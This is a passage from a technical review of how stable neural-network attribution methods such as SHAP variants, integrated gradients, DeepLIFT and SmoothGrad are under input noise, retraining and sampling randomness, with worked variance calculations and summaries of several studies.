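| KernelSHAP | 93.6 | 78.2 | 108.8 | 79.1 |

GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP appear six to nine times less stable than the other two methods on the original time series. But Rezaei and Liu don't mention fixing the random seeds, and they used default settings where possible. Captum's defaults are 5 draws for GradientSHAP and 25 coalitions for KernelSHAP, far too few for a series of 500 readings. The gap therefore probably reflects both the noise and the randomness of the estimators.

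GradientSHAP is a random version of integrated gradients, so for a rough estimate, suppose that noise alone would change its scores by the same 13.2. Since independent variances add, noise would then explain only $(13.2/81.7)^2$, or about 3%, of GradientSHAP's squared change on InceptionTime, and sampling would explain the rest. This only illustrates how large the sampling part could be, because the two methods may have used different baselines.

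The same calculation gives a very different result on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements. On InceptionTime, integrated gradients changed by 117.3 and GradientSHAP by 149.3, so input noise could explain about 62% of GradientSHAP's squared change. Even within this study, sampling methods are therefore not consistently several times less stable than integrated gradients.

Averaging over ten noise draws doesn't separate the effect of input noise from sampling error. Distances are never negative, so averaging them can't cancel the sampling errors and only gives a more precise measurement of the two effects combined. Repeating the test without input noise would measure the sampling error directly.

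The frequency results fit this explanation. Switching to frequencies reduced the change by more than 90% for the two deterministic methods on InceptionTime, but only by 54% for GradientSHAP and 16% for KernelSHAP. If most of KernelSHAP's change comes from having too few coalitions, changing how the signal is represented wouldn't help much. However, the measure doesn't adjust for the size of the scores, and frequency maps often have most of their scores near zero. This could reduce the measured change without making the ranking more stable.

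### How much retraining changes attributions

The clearest evidence on signals comes from Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*. They used 873,710 ECGs, each reduced to one representative heartbeat, and trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of nine diagnoses. They applied 12 attribution methods to these networks, including all six main methods except KernelSHAP.

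For most methods, the average correlation between the maps of two networks trained on the same task was between 0.41 and 0.65. The lowest was 0.29, for a variant of Grad-CAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad. The networks' average area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) for all nine diagnoses, so poor classification doesn't explain the disagreement.

Suppose each network's map is a common pattern plus an independent pattern of its own, and all the maps have equal variance. The correlation between two maps is then the common pattern's share of the variance. These correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 would mean that 35% to 59% of the variance within a map is specific to one training run.

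The researchers added no test noise, so these figures give a zero-noise baseline for tests that retrain the model. A correlation of 0.5 between the maps of a network trained on clean ECGs and one trained at 10 dB could occur even if the noise had no effect. Averaging maps across networks reduces the variation between runs. If the maps of single networks had a correlation of 0.5, the average maps of two separate groups of ten networks would have a correlation of about 0.91.

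Research on images had suggested the same a few years earlier. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 networks for each setting and divided the size of the average map by the size of the standard deviation across networks. They call this a signal-to-noise ratio, but it is a ratio of amplitudes and describes training randomness rather than input noise. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last column roughly converts this ratio into the share of a single map's power that comes from training randomness.

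| Method | Ratio | Share from training |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 15% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 67% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 70% |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 74% |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 87% |

The figure for SHAP may be too high because Woerl and colleagues treat every attribution method as deterministic. If their version of SHAP sampled at random, they counted its sampling error as training noise.

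They also trained networks from the same starting weights, which raised the ratio for the plain gradient from 0.69 to 0.83. If the average map was equally strong in both cases, the remaining randomness in training still produced about 70% of the original variance. Fixing the starting weights is therefore not enough to make retrained networks comparable.

Averaging the maps of $n$ networks raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. This helps show which features of the data are related to a class, which was the researchers' goal. It doesn't explain the decisions of a single network in use at a hospital, because that network's own quirks affect them.

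With small datasets, even the most important features can change rank from one training run to the next. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, trained networks to recognise virus infections from proteins, fats and other molecules in lung cells. Their two datasets had 60 and 120 samples but thousands of features. They ran DeepSHAP on ten training runs per setting, varying only the starting weights and dropout. Some molecules that ranked near the top on average fell to the middle in individual runs. Others ranked very low in most runs but occasionally came near the top, so a single run could have made them look important.

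Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 irrelevant random features and trained new networks. With smaller hidden layers, adding more of these features moved the ranking of the real features further from the original. Enlarging the part of the network that received the irrelevant features and shrinking the other part stabilised the ranking but made predictions worse. With larger hidden layers, the same adjustment made the ranking less stable, so these results don't support a general rule for choosing layer sizes.

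Whether training or sampling causes more disagreement also depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explanation seed separately for KernelSHAP on tabular data. Training usually caused more disagreement on datasets with 392 and 988 rows, and sampling caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 rows. A likely reason is that models trained on a small dataset can differ more from each other. Hwang and colleagues didn't vary both seeds together, so they couldn't measure how the two sources interact.

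Their results also show why it isn't enough to split the variance of the scores. On one of the large datasets, the Euclidean distances between runs were almost always small compared with a random reference. Yet for one type of network, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs on the same model and person. A noise test can account for this by calculating the top-k overlap between runs on the same noise draw and between runs on different draws. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.55, noise has reduced the overlap by only 0.05, but a reader who saw only the 0.55 might blame noise for much more.

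### Treating attributions as distributions

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, rank features by the distribution of their scores over many trained models. They draw a random sample of the training data with replacement, train a model on it, and compute SHAP values for the data left out. After repeating this many times, they give feature $j$ the score

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

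Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total importance is exactly zero, $m_j$ is its median importance in the other runs, and $s_j$ is its standard deviation. A feature scores highly if it contributes often, strongly and consistently. A median of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same score as a median of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A simulation with 10 useful and 990 irrelevant features compared RoSHAP scores from repeated runs with ordinary SHAP values from a single run. The single run put only four useful features in the top ten and gave the strongest one a score of zero. With 1,000 repetitions, RoSHAP ranked the strongest feature first and placed eight useful features in the top 12. Ten repetitions also placed eight in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked useful feature came 317th, compared with 85th after 1,000 repetitions.

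However, the single run seems unusually bad. The strongest feature had a nonzero score in all 1,000 repetitions, so a single run would rarely miss it. It would have been fairer to compare RoSHAP with the average performance of many single runs.

Treating zeros separately is useful for noise tests. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit near its threshold, GradientSHAP with default settings gave both features a score of zero in 40% of runs. A mean and standard deviation describe such scores poorly, and the intervals in the table of repetitions don't apply to them. The share of zeros and the median of the other scores would describe them better.

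RoSHAP doesn't replace the nested design, because its standard deviation combines the variation from every source that changes between repetitions. If a researcher used it with a sampling method on noisy data, a low score could come from the noise, the training or the sampling.

### Why zero spread isn't evidence of accuracy

Running integrated gradients or DeepLIFT twice on the same model, input and baseline gives identical scores, but this shows only that the methods have no random step. For the ReLU unit with input $(1, 0.2)$, DeepLIFT always gives the first feature 0.167, while its exact Shapley value is 0.1. Shapley value sampling with 25 orders estimates this value more accurately, even though its scores vary between runs. Their standard deviation is 0.020, so the typical error is less than a third of DeepLIFT's constant error of 0.067.

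Low spread under input noise can be misleading too. Chiaburu and colleagues found that small amounts of noise caused no variation in the plain gradient of a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption, probably because the noise never pushed a ReLU across its threshold. The features' contributions could still have changed, as they do in a linear model when the inputs change but the gradient stays constant.

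In the test by Rezaei and Liu, DeepLIFT had the smallest change of the four methods on InceptionTime and FordA. But when they set the inputs with non-negligible DeepLIFT scores to zero, the predicted class never changed, compared with 42% or 43% of samples for the other three methods. DeepLIFT's result was also 0% when they used frequencies instead of time steps. On ResNet, it was 52% for time steps and 97% for frequencies. A result of exactly 0% in every version of the test on one network may indicate a software problem, which the low spread would not have revealed.

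Hwang and colleagues also tried cluster-centre backgrounds, which gave stable explanations that differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed by more than a random reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly chosen background rows, which vary more between runs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a general statistical problem. Its title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper separates estimation error, which repeated runs can measure, from other failures, such as several incompatible explanations fitting the model equally well. It recommends applying the same analysis to an untrained network with random weights.

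Arends and colleagues ran this kind of check on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. As they randomized its trained weights layer by layer, most methods' maps lost nearly all correlation with the originals, but those from SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation kept some. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.82 between retrained networks may therefore come partly from the shape of the heartbeat or the structure of the network. Still, SmoothGrad did identify readings that mattered to the network. Replacing the 30% it scored highest reduced the area under the ROC curve to about 0.50, the largest fall for any of the 12 methods.
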